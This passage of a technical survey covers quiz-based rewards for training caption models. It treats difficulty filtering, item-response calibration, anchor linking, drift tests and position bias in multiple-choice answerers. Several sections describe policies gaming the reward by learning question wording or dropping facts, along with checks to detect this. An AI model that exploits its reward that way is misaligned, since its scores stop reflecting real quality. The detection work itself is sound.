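For a group of eight, the bonus is largest near pass rates of 12% and 88%, although Duncun and colleagues describe it as favouring uncertain problems near 50%. Once s² exceeds about 0.38, a problem with a predicted pass rate of 90% ranks above an equally uncertain one at 50%. This will be common for problems the program has rarely seen, since the difficulty variance starts at 1. The bonus therefore mainly encourages exploration, and the total is no longer a probability.

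### FADE and simpler filters

The simplest filter drops problems that every rollout solves or none solves. DAPO-Filter does this after generating the rollouts, then draws replacement problems. GRESO avoids generating some of those rollouts by using past rewards to skip problems in advance, and PCL trains a separate network to predict pass rates. VIP and GVM instead give some problems more rollouts than others.

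Duncun and colleagues ran each method with its own pass-rate estimates and again with FADE's. They averaged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores over five maths benchmarks and three training runs. The model scored 37.0 with uniform sampling.

| Method | Own estimates | FADE's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| PCL | 35.0 | 37.9 |
| DAPO-Filter | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| GRESO | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| VIP | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| GVM | 42.7 | 45.5 |

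A simple filter scored about two points higher than uniform sampling, and FADE's estimates added about two more. PCL shows that using a poor predictor can be worse than using none. On a smaller Llama model, FADE gained 1.3 to 1.8 points. The standard deviations between runs were at most 0.42 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

FADE also predicted pass rates more accurately than DPS, a method that tracks each problem separately. Across a training run, FADE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with pass rates from eight fresh rollouts, compared with 0.64 for DPS. Testing every problem afresh reached 0.95 but took 42.8 GPU hours, while FADE took 0.06.

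GVM's score fell from 45.5 to 43.9 when the abilities and difficulties shared one rate of forgetting instead of having separate rates. It fell to 43.4 without the shared abilities and to 44.1 without a difficulty for each problem.

The paper gives a budget of 1.44 million rollouts, but it describes 450 steps of 256 problems with eight rollouts each, which total only 0.92 million. At that rate, the program would visit the average problem less than once. The results are therefore mostly evidence that FADE predicts well for problems it has rarely or never encountered, and weaker evidence that it learns each problem's difficulty over many visits.

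FADE also can't fully separate progress from item drift. The skill numbers z average zero over the training set by construction, so z · θ can rise for algebra and fall for geometry, but its average over all problems can't rise. If the policy improves equally on everything, the change shows up as lower difficulties. This does little harm when predicting pass rates, but it would mislead anyone who used the difficulties to look for leaked items.

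A quiz version would have two further problems. FADE has no guessing floor, and the wording of a question about a picture is a weak predictor of whether captions will mention the answer. The shared abilities would then predict less, and the program would depend more on repeated visits to each item.

### Whether to filter at all

Filtering may speed up training more than it improves the final model. When Zhou and colleagues selected problems with an estimated difficulty of 0.5, accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 was between 67.9% and 69.8%, depending on how they estimated difficulty. Random selection reached 67.4%. Most of the filters reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than random selection, but many hard problems stayed unsolved.

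One method reuses old rollouts, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write than the old policy was. The estimated difficulty is the weighted share of failures. If a stored success has weight 3 and a stored failure has weight 1, the difficulty is 0.25 instead of the unweighted 0.5. A quiz program could do the same with stored captions and their marks, without asking the answerer anything new.

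The items with the most disagreement aren't necessarily the best ones to learn from either. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, through a GRPO run. The overall order of difficulty stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved in and out of any given difficulty band, and some became harder again after becoming easier. The researchers then compared training schedules that re-estimated difficulty as the policy changed:

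| Schedule | Test accuracy, three runs |
|---|---|
| Medium problems throughout | 64.5% |
| Easy to moderately hard | 65.9% |
| Continuing to harder problems | 64.1% |

Moving to somewhat harder problems helped, but moving to even harder ones removed the gain. The evidence for a gain of 1.4 points is only moderate, given three runs and a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the best schedule.

Filtering is harder to justify for quiz questions than for whole problems. A maths problem that the policy always solves wastes eight long rollouts, whereas a quiz question that every caption passes wastes only eight short answers and can still catch a later omission. For example, if a question asks about a dog in the image, a caption that leaves out the dog loses a mark. Without that question, the omission isn't penalised, and the policy may slowly stop mentioning the dog. Dropping a whole image saves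 much more compute, and it makes sense when captions of that image almost never get different results on any question.

### Frozen and updated item parameters

Yazdani and colleagues used RRT to test whether item parameters need updating during training. They trained one policy with the parameter network frozen and another with the network updated on new judgments. The average score was 75.5 with updates and 75.2 without, and the share of criteria met was half a point higher with updates. Updating therefore had at most a small benefit in this comparison, which used only one training run per condition.

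Updating the network also improved its predictions only slightly. The correlation between the criteria's predicted pass probabilities and their observed pass rates at the next training step was 0.58 with the frozen network and 0.60 with the updated one. Drift was probably a smaller problem here than the difficulty of predicting pass rates from text.

The updated difficulties mix the two kinds of drift. RRT keeps the prior mean of the qualities at 0, even after the policy has improved. When outputs start to pass more criteria, the network can fit this change by lowering the difficulties, while the prior keeps pulling the qualities back towards 0. For two criteria that the researchers chose as examples, the predicted difficulty fell as the pass rate rose, even though the criteria had not changed.

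This does little harm to training, because shifting all the qualities and difficulties together doesn't change the order of the rollouts. But comparing early and late estimates can't show how much the policy has improved, or whether one criterion has drifted, unless the estimates are on the same scale.

### Anchor items and linking

Examination boards have the same problem when this year's candidates take a different paper from last year's. They include some old questions, called anchor items, in the new paper and use them to put both years' results on one scale. This adjustment is called linking.

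Suppose a designer calibrates four questions with captions from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), and again with captions from a late one. Both calibrations use the Rasch model and set the average caption quality to 0. A fifth question is new.

| Question | Early difficulty | Late difficulty | Change | Late difficulty on the early scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
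| Collar | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Weather | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Boat | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Flag (new) | – | 0.4 | – | 1.2 |

The first three questions are the anchors, and their estimated difficulty fell by 0.8 units on average. Each calibration set its own average caption quality to 0, so if the anchors are stable, the captions must have improved by 0.8. Adding 0.8 to every late difficulty puts it on the early scale. After this adjustment, the boat question is still 1.2 units easier than it was, which the policy's progress can't explain, and the new flag question is slightly harder than the boat question used to be.

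The result depends on the choice of anchors. If the designer had included the boat question, the average change would have been −1.1. The policy would seem to have improved by 1.1, and the three good questions would seem to have become harder. Test designers therefore link the scales, remove any anchor that has moved too much, and repeat.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares language models' results on translated benchmarks. To link each language to English, it uses as anchors the quarter of items whose rank varies least between languages. The same approach could work with checkpoints in place of languages, but it assumes that the most stable items are the sound ones. If most of a quiz has leaked, the leaked items will be consistent with each other and the sound ones will look like outliers.

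A model with separate discriminations needs one more adjustment, because each calibration also sets the spread of qualities to 1. If the late captions are more alike, one unit on the late scale represents a smaller difference in quality, so the designer has to rescale the late difficulties as well as shift them. The scaling factor is the ratio of the anchors' spreads on the two scales.

Linking also needs far more captions than one training group provides. With 400 captions per checkpoint, the standard error is at best 0.1 for each difficulty and 0.14 for a change in difficulty. With eight captions, the standard error of a change is at best 1.0, which is too large to detect the drift of the boat question. Generating 400 captions per image is practical for a few hundred images, but not for all 75,000.

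### Testing items for drift

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if examinees of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it. Examination boards check for DIF to find questions that are unfair to one group of candidates. For a quiz reward, the two groups can be captions from an early checkpoint and captions from a late one.

A simple method is to sort the captions by their score on the other questions and compare only captions with similar scores. In this invented example, each checkpoint supplies 140 captions:

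| Score on other questions | Checkpoint | Captions | Pass the collar question | Pass the boat question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Early | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Late | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| High | Early | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| High | Late | 100 | 60 | 85 |

The pass rate rises from 31% to 49% for the collar question and from 31% to 75% for the boat question. But the collar question is as hard as before for captions with similar scores, since 20% of the low-scoring captions and 60% of the high-scoring ones pass at both checkpoints. Its pass rate rises only because more captions score high. The boat question has become easier for both groups, with the odds of passing about four times as high.

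The comparison works only if the two groups overlap in ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ran into this problem when they looked for leaked benchmark questions by comparing models released before and after a benchmark. The older models were so much weaker that few could be matched with a newer one, and on GSM8K the estimated effect was +1.7 or −0.8 depending on how they averaged the items. They got a stable estimate only when they chose a benchmark where the two groups' abilities overlapped. Comparing the first checkpoint with the last could fail in the same way, so it is safer to compare neighbouring checkpoints.

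A short quiz can also make good items look as if they have drifted. If there are only four other questions, captions with the same score can still differ in quality, and those from late in training will tend to be better. Pooling similar questions over many images, such as all the questions about colour, makes the comparison less noisy but doesn't remove this bias. Using more anchor questions reduces it.

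DIF also doesn't show why an item changed. The late captions may really describe boats better. Xiao and Cheng checked for memorisation by comparing each question with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorised the original should do better on the original.

The test used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Their accuracy was 0.187 higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for the untrained model. For models trained only on the legitimate training set, the adjusted gap was −0.012. The subtraction is needed because paraphrasing can make a question harder for all models. On HellaSwag, for example, clean models scored about 0.21 higher on the original wording.

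In a caption quiz, the corresponding measure is

(late original − late paraphrase) − (early original − early paraphrase)

where each term is a pass rate. Suppose the boat question rises from 31% to 75%, and its paraphrase rises from 29% to 72%. The measure is only 0.01, so the captions probably do describe the boat better. If the paraphrase rises only to 40%, the measure is 0.33, and the captions have probably adapted to the wording.

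A check based on paraphrased questions can miss models that were trained on the paraphrases themselves. Such models passed Xiao and Cheng's check, with a gap of −0.091, but were detected using entirely new questions on the same skill. A designer should therefore also keep some questions that never enter the reward.

Drift may matter less for rankings than for absolute scores. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original and paraphrased questions, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997 because the models had gained about equally from any leaks. Group training is similarly protected, because an item that becomes easier for every caption does not change how the captions compare. The reward becomes biased when the easier item favours some captions, such as those that copy the question writer's phrases.

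### When the answerer changes

With anchor items alone, a designer can't tell a new answerer that makes every question easier from a better policy. The designer can check by storing captions and having the current answerer take the quiz on them again. An exam board has no equivalent check, because it can't bring back last year's pupils exactly as they were. Since the captions and questions haven't changed, any lasting change in the marks must come from the answerer or its settings.

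*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on judges that monitor a language model product. The judge regularly rescores some outputs from a fixed set that has human scores. A decline in the product doesn't affect the judge's scores on these outputs, but a change in the judge shifts the gap between its scores and the human ones.

Checking repeatedly for such a change causes false alarms. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running bet, which starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each score on the gap having moved. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often it is checked.

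When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter prompt for the judge was harder to identify because it also set off the alarm for the product. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 240 on a second one, where the prompt had a larger effect. To attribute the change correctly, the program has to score the fixed outputs often enough to detect the judge's change soon after the first alarm.

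A quiz designer can use the same method without human scores by comparing new marks on the stored captions with the original answerer's marks. If the answerer runs locally and deterministically, even one changed answer is worth investigating. However, this comparison can't show whether the policy has learned the questions' wording, because the stored captions date from before it did.

### Adaptive questions across training checkpoints

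If the useful questions change during training, a program can choose new ones along the way. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this for evaluation in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used results from 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

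At every checkpoint, the program picks questions one at a time by how informative they are, much as RRT picks criteria, until it reaches a set number. On HellaSwag, it picked very easy questions for the early checkpoints and steadily harder ones for later checkpoints.

The researchers compared this with randomly chosen questions, scored either by plain accuracy or by estimated ability. Rank distance is the gap between a model's predicted and true rank on a related benchmark. Variation measures how much the score jumps between checkpoints relative to its overall change. The last column shows how consistently the score rises during training, with 1 being perfectly consistent.

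| Questions | Method | Rank distance | Variation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Adaptive | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random, estimated ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Adaptive | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

Estimating ability made the scores better at predicting other benchmarks, and choosing questions adaptively made them steadier. With ten questions, the adaptive method did about as well on rank distance and variation as plain accuracy did with 500. Near the end of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag was no longer clearly rising, but its estimated ability still was.

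Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. A set of 100 random questions from the MMLU benchmark contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to discriminate poorly between stronger and weaker models, so the program seldom picks them.

The number of questions the program needed to reach a fixed level of precision also changed, from about 20 early in one model's training to more than 80 midway. A quiz of constant length may therefore be longer than necessary at one stage and too short at another.

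These gains won't carry over fully to a caption quiz. The benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of calibrated questions, while *CapRL* has at most five for each image. Checkpoints from a whole pretraining run also differ far more than eight captions from one policy do. The calibration has an upper limit too, because any questions that none of the 102 models could answer get about the same maximum difficulty. The estimates therefore don't show which of those questions are harder for a stronger model. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the parameters regularly.

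### Retiring and replacing items

These checks point to different actions, depending on what changed:

| Evidence | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all captions pass, and the anchors have become easier too | The policy improved | Ask the item less often |
| The pass rate stays at the no-text rate | The item is too hard or has a wrong key | Check the key, then try again at a later checkpoint |
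| The item rises more than the anchors, and its paraphrase does too | The policy improved on this kind of content | Keep the item |
| The item rises more than the anchors, but its paraphrase does not | The policy learned the wording | Retire it and check similar items |
| Marks on stored captions change | The answerer changed | Restore the old answerer or recalibrate all items |

One group in which all eight captions pass is too little evidence for pausing an item, because this happens 43% of the time even when the item's true pass rate is 90%. Three such groups in a row happen only 8% of the time at that pass rate, but still 29% of the time at 95%. Even after three, it is better to keep asking the item occasionally, so that the policy still loses reward if it starts leaving out the fact that the item tests.

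New items should cover the same kinds of content as the ones they replace. If a designer keeps replacing easy questions about objects with hard ones about small print, the reward will gradually become a test of small print. Designers can use a model that predicts difficulty from text to find candidates, but each one still needs the key check, the no-text test and calibration on recent captions. For four-option questions, a pass rate of about 68% is a reasonable target, or a little lower if the policy is improving quickly.

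Replacing only a minority of the items at a time is also safer. If every question changes at once, no anchors are left, and the designer can't tell whether a fall in the average score comes from harder questions or a worse policy. Every caption in a group should get the same version of the quiz, so changes have to wait until the group is complete.

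## Position, letter and format biases in the answering model

A model answering a multiple-choice question has to pick an option even when the caption doesn't settle the answer. It then often defaults to a particular letter or position, such as A or the last option. The grading program can't distinguish these choices from ones based on the caption, so part of the reward depends on where the correct option is placed.

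### How an answer comes to depend on the order

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked the small model Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off and rotated the four options so that each one appeared once under each letter. The model chose A every time, so it was right when A was "heat" and wrong when A was "electrical", "solar" or "light". In the three wrong cases, "heat" still had a probability of 0.32 to 0.44, so the model had some ability to identify the answer, but its preference for A was stronger.

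Several faults can make a mark depend on the presentation:

- With a letter preference, the answerer favours a symbol such as A, wherever it appears in the list.
- With a place preference, it favours the first or last option, whatever the label.
- Sensitivity to layout means that changes such as writing "(A)" instead of "A" affect the choice.
- In a reading-off error, the answerer reaches the right answer, but the program records another one. For example, a program that takes the first capital letter would mark the reply "A red frisbee, so C" as A.

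Uncertainty makes position and letter biases much worse. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models and compared questions where reordering the options changed a model's choice with questions where it did not. In a typical case, when one question of each kind was picked at random, the one where the choice changed had the smaller probability gap between its top two options 85% of the time.

The order of the options can also affect a model's judgment when it is not guessing blindly. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research paper with a version containing a planted flaw, and often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When the more capable models did this, their explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw in over 86% of cases. They could usually find the flaw, but whether they acted on it depended on the order.

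### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in a benchmark to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5 scored highest when they were at C (74.2%) and lowest when they were at D (60.9%).

They then tried to separate the effect of the option letters from the effect of the options' positions. Removing the letters and asking GPT-3.5 to write out its chosen option reduced the spread in accuracy across positions of the correct answer from 5.5 points to 1.0. Keeping the letters but shuffling them, so that B might label the first option, left the spread at 5.1. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although some other models still had a strong position preference without any letters.

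*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) considered this evidence inconclusive because the effect of shuffling varied so much between models. Using rare symbols as labels didn't remove the bias. More recent results suggest the cause depends on the task. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from very long lists favoured early options even when the numbering ran backwards, which suggests that the bias came from the options' position rather than their labels.

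The preferred option also differs between models. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and LLaMA models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D. A designer therefore has to measure the preference of the specific model that answers the quiz.

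*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving the key, this time on newer models. The table shows by how many points accuracy on MMLU differs between the best and worst letters for the key.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
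| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Their conclusion that larger models are less biased is roughly true when the models reason first, but for direct answers the 235B model had a larger gap than the 8B one. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GPT-5.2. In 2023, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step reduced its spread only from 5.5 to 4.5. Language also matters, as GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions even with reasoning.

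Strong models now show little order bias on easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on at most 2.4% of the items in three small classification sets when the answer options were rotated. Ok and colleagues also checked whether changing the order affects answers more than asking again does. On MMLU questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a different answer 1.7% of the time when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%, a small but clear effect of order.

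The bias tends to be larger in small models that reply directly, which quiz rewards often use. But the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, and a caption that plainly states the answer should make a letter preference matter much less. The gaps in a quiz will therefore depend on how often captions don't clearly answer the question.

### What a preference for A does to a score

Suppose the answerer can work out the answer from the caption 40% of the time. Otherwise, it picks A with probability 0.55 and each of the other three letters with probability 0.15. Its chance of a correct answer is

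0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73 if the key is A

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.49 if the key is B, C or D

The average over the four positions is 0.55, the same as for an answerer that guesses evenly. Average accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the preference.

A bias toward option A when guessing distorts the estimated difficulty of individual questions. A designer who assumes a guessing floor of 0.25 would estimate the pass probability without guessing as (0.73 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.64 with the key at A, and as 0.32 with the key elsewhere. The true value is 0.40 in both cases. With a discrimination of 1, the question looks 0.98 units too easy in the first case and 0.35 units too hard in the second, although only the order of the options differs.

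The no-text test goes wrong in the same way if the order of the answer options is fixed. When the correct answer to a fair question is at A, the model gets it right without the text 55% of the time, so the question would meet the limit of at most 8 correct answers in 20 only 13% of the time.

Suppose two equally good captions get this question with the options in different orders. The key is A for the first caption and C for the second, so their expected marks are 0.73 and 0.49. The first caption gets the mark when the second doesn't 37% of the time, and the reverse happens 13% of the time. To match the first caption's expected mark, the second would have to let the answerer work out the answer 68% of the time instead of 40%.

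If the program never shuffles the options, scores also depend on where the question writer puts the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions, and that most of them favoured A in mathematics. If 60% of the correct answers were at A, the example answerer would average 0.63 instead of 0.55. Storing the correct answer as text and assigning the letters at random avoids this.

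### The cost of each remedy

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options for every query. No caption then has an advantage on average, but any one comparison can still be unfair. Using one random order for the whole group is just as easy and removes this unfairness, because the correct answer has the same letter for every caption.

In full rotation, the designer asks the question with the correct option at each letter in turn and averages the scores, so a four-option question takes four answers. The designer can instead estimate the model's letter preference and correct for it, which takes one answer per question after an initial calibration.

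The table gives the variance in a caption's mark due to chance, for the example answerer and for an extreme one that always picks A when the caption doesn't settle the question. The calculation treats repeated answers as independent.

| Remedy | Answers per question | Example answerer | Always A when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each query | 1 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Same random order for the group | 1 | 0.237 | 0.180 |
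| Perfect letter correction | 1 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Four separate random orders | 4 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Full rotation | 4 | 0.059 | 0.045 |

When the order is randomized each time, a biased answerer's marks are no noisier than those of one that guesses evenly. Most of the variance comes from whether the answerer can work out the answer on a given attempt and, if not, whether it guesses correctly. Sharing the order within the group removes only 4% of the variance in the example, but 27% for the extreme answerer. Sharing takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to do it.

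However, a shared order makes some questions more useful than others. With the key at A, a caption that settles the question passes with probability 1 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.55, a difference of 0.45. With the key elsewhere, the difference is 0.85. A designer could make lucky guesses less likely by always putting the key at a letter the answerer rarely guesses, but the answerer might then miss answers that the caption supports only weakly, as Phi-3-mini did with the radiator.

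Full rotation reduces noise mainly because it collects four answers. Four answers are usually more useful when they come from four different questions. With the invented variances from the reliability section, where one caption covers the boat and another the collar, four questions asked once each leave an error variance of 0.053, not counting the answerer's preferences for certain captions, while one question asked four times leaves 0.143.

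Rotation also covers only four of the 24 possible orders. When Ok and colleagues tried other balanced sets of four orders, the answer changed on about one in ten of the questions where it had been stable under rotation.

### Correcting for the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, treats the probability of each letter as the product of two things, the preference for the letter and the belief in the option it labels:

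P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option

The method works in three steps:

1. Take a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, take the geometric mean of its probability over the rotations. Every option appears once under every letter, so the beliefs contribute the same factor to each mean, and the differences between the means give the letter preference.
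3. Average the preferences over the sample. For all other questions, divide the letter probabilities by this average and choose the largest result.

Suppose the answerer assigns options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, and its estimated preferences are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing each probability by the corresponding preference gives 1.25, 1.50, 0.60 and 0.40, so the corrected answer is B instead of A.

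With a 5% sample and four options, the method takes 15% more answers than asking every question once. It also needs the letter probabilities, which are easy to get from a model that runs locally. If the answerer is frozen, a designer can calibrate once on stored captions and use the result throughout training. However, Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the preference again if the material changes a lot, as captions can during training.

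Another method is to ask each question twice, reversing the options the second time, and multiply each option's two probabilities. This cancels a bias that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but only partly removes a preference for A alone. If the example answerer has no idea which option is correct, an option listed first and then last gets 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.083, while one listed second and then third gets 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.023.

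Ok and colleagues compared these methods on benchmarks with at least three options per question. The gap is again the difference between the best and worst letter for the key. Batch calibration is like PriDe but divides by the average letter probabilities.

| Method | Answers per question | Gap in points | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.7 | – |
| PriDe | 1 | 9.6 | +0.5 |
| Batch calibration | 1 | 8.2 | +0.5 |
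| Both orders multiplied | 2 | 8.2 | +2.8 |
| Batch calibration, then both orders | 2 | 4.6 | +2.9 |

PriDe and the two-order method reduced the gap by similar amounts. But PriDe hardly changed the share of questions whose answer depends on the order, while the two-order method reduced it by about a third.

The researchers explain this by splitting the unevenness of the letter choices, measured as a standard deviation, into two factors:

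unevenness = share of questions whose answer changes × skew of the answers to those questions

The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the changing answers. Suppose one answerer changes its answer on 40% of questions, and those answers are A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. Its unevenness is 0.40 × 0.087 = 0.035. Another answerer changes on only 8% of questions but always chooses A on them, so its unevenness is 0.08 × 0.433, also 0.035. A letter correction should help the second answerer far more, since the first has only a weak preference to remove. A designer should measure both the change rate and the skew before choosing a remedy.

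About 39% of the questions that the two-order method stabilised got a wrong answer. This is disappointing on a benchmark but often harmless in a quiz, because when the caption doesn't contain the fact, a consistently wrong answer is better than an occasional lucky one.

Ok and colleagues describe a stricter rule that counts a question as passed only if the answer is right in both of two orders. If the example answerer guesses independently each time, its average floor falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. An answerer that misreads 5% of good captions would then pass them 90% of the time instead of 95%, a small loss in comparison. But the rule wouldn't filter out guesses based on general knowledge, such as that a fire engine is red, because they don't depend on the order.

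Voting over several orders can also help in practice. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D too often. *PageRecall* then asked each question in three orders and took the majority answer, which raised test accuracy from 0.840 to 0.920. That gain came from only four changed answers.

A designer can also train the answerer to be more consistent before freezing it. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tested this, with mixed results. On PreferenceBench, a set of judging tasks, the trained model was consistent 87.2% of the time when labels and order changed together, as in training, but 66.9% of the time when only the order changed. On JudgeBench, it was consistent 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed.

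### Sampling rounds in CapRL and placements in LineupRL

*CapRL* reported a lower score with one answer per caption (47.3) than with four (48.4) or eight (48.3), which Xing and colleagues attributed to the answerer's option preferences. Option bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The program shuffled the options for every query, even in the run with one answer, so the preferences couldn't favour any type of caption on average. They did add noise to single comparisons, but in the worked example option order accounts for 4% of the variance of a mark, or 27% for the extreme answerer. Going from one answer to four reduces all the random variance, including that from lucky guesses. It also lets the quiz cover more questions about the image, so a caption's reward depends less on which question the program drew.

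The benchmark results don't settle the effect of shuffling the options. Going from one answer per caption to four raised the score from 58.1 to 59.9 on InfoVQA but only from 36.5 to 37.1 on MMMU, where eight answers gave 36.5 again. A better test would keep four answers per caption in every run and change only the shuffling. One run could ask four questions with the options in a fixed order, and another could ask the same four with the options in random order.

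*LineupRL* controls position exactly by showing its scorer the true series at each of the four positions in turn. A scorer that always picks the first series is therefore right exactly once in four attempts, whatever the caption contains. With random positions, the same scorer could be right anywhere from zero to four times by chance.

Rotation makes more sense for *LineupRL* than for *CapRL* because *LineupRL* has only one question per caption, so it can't use the extra answers for other questions. The three distractors stay in the same order relative to each other, so rotation may not remove a preference between two distractors. Such a preference affects the reward only if it changes how often the scorer picks the true series.

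### Order effects in judges

A judge that compares two outputs also has a position bias. Anand had judges compare systems in both orders and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand also collected 53 published results from such comparisons, and the order effect was 1.23 times their median claimed gain.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that response-order bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Rollouts in a training group are often close in quality, so a reward based on pairwise comparisons should judge each pair in both orders. A caption quiz avoids response-order bias because the answerer reads one caption at a time.

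Rotation can also spread the work over several judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, assign judges to outputs in a fixed cycle, so that each judge scores equally often. Let G be the variance between repeated outputs from the same model, L the variance in leniency between judges and E the remaining noise. With K judges, n tasks and B judgments per task, the variance of a system's average score, apart from differences between tasks, is

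all judges score each output: (K × G + E) / (n × B)

one random judge per output: (G + L + E) / (n × B)

judges in a cycle: (G + E) / (n × B)

The cycle cancels the differences in leniency and still lets every judgment cover a new output. On MT-Bench, with five judges and five judgments per task, it reduced the variance by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. The top-ranked system differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time when one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, and 20% of the time with the cycle.

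A quiz designer with several answerers should rotate them across questions rather than captions, so that no caption gains an advantage from having the best answerer. Neither kind of rotation cancels a preference that all the answerers share.

### Layout and the place of a fact in the text

The layout of the question can change the bias without removing it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, the spread in accuracy was 5.5 points with plain capital letters, 8.1 with capitals in brackets and 3.8 with numbers. These figures are a reason to keep the same layout throughout training, but they come from one old model and don't justify preferring numbers today.

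Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model toward one letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions and answers out of random words, so that a model could score no better than 25% without outside clues. They then made the same letter correct for every question and for the five worked examples in the prompt. Some models scored over 95% because they had picked up the pattern from the examples. A quiz prompt should therefore either contain no examples or vary their correct letters.

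The caption should come before the question and the options. Most language models process text from left to right, so the caption can affect how they process an option only if it comes before that option. Ok and colleagues used this order for their reading-comprehension benchmarks.

Shuffling the options doesn't remove bias from where a fact appears in the caption. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or end than in the middle. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Captions are much shorter than 20 documents, so the effect is probably smaller there, but it could matter for long summaries or agent memories. Unlike a letter preference with shuffled options, this position bias can consistently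 favour one way of writing.

### Free-text answers

Nowak and colleagues replace the option letters with dashes and have the model write out the full text of its answer. A small embedding model then records the option most similar to this text. Across the benchmarks, this reduced the variance in accuracy between key positions to about a third, with a small loss of accuracy and about 3% more computation. On the random-word questions, several models fell to near 25%, but some still scored about 50%.

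The method also avoids some errors in which the model reasons its way to the right answer but gives the wrong letter. Gemma 3 12B did this in one of the paper's examples, while writing out the answer led to the right option. However, an embedding may not distinguish well between options with almost identical wording, such as "between steps 0 and 3" and "between steps 4 and 7". The answerer can also still guess, because it sees the options.

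Removing the answer options makes guessing much harder and eliminates the answering model's preferences among them. A second model can then compare the answer with the stored key. Chandak and colleagues found that this matching agreed with careful grading better than multiple choice did, and better than a judge without a reference answer.

Matching free-text answers to the key adds errors. If the key is "navy" and the answerer writes "blue", a strict matcher rejects the answer and a lenient one accepts it. Some questions also have a single right answer only when the answerer is given options. Without them, a correct answer to "What is on the beach?" could name the dog, the boats or the sand.

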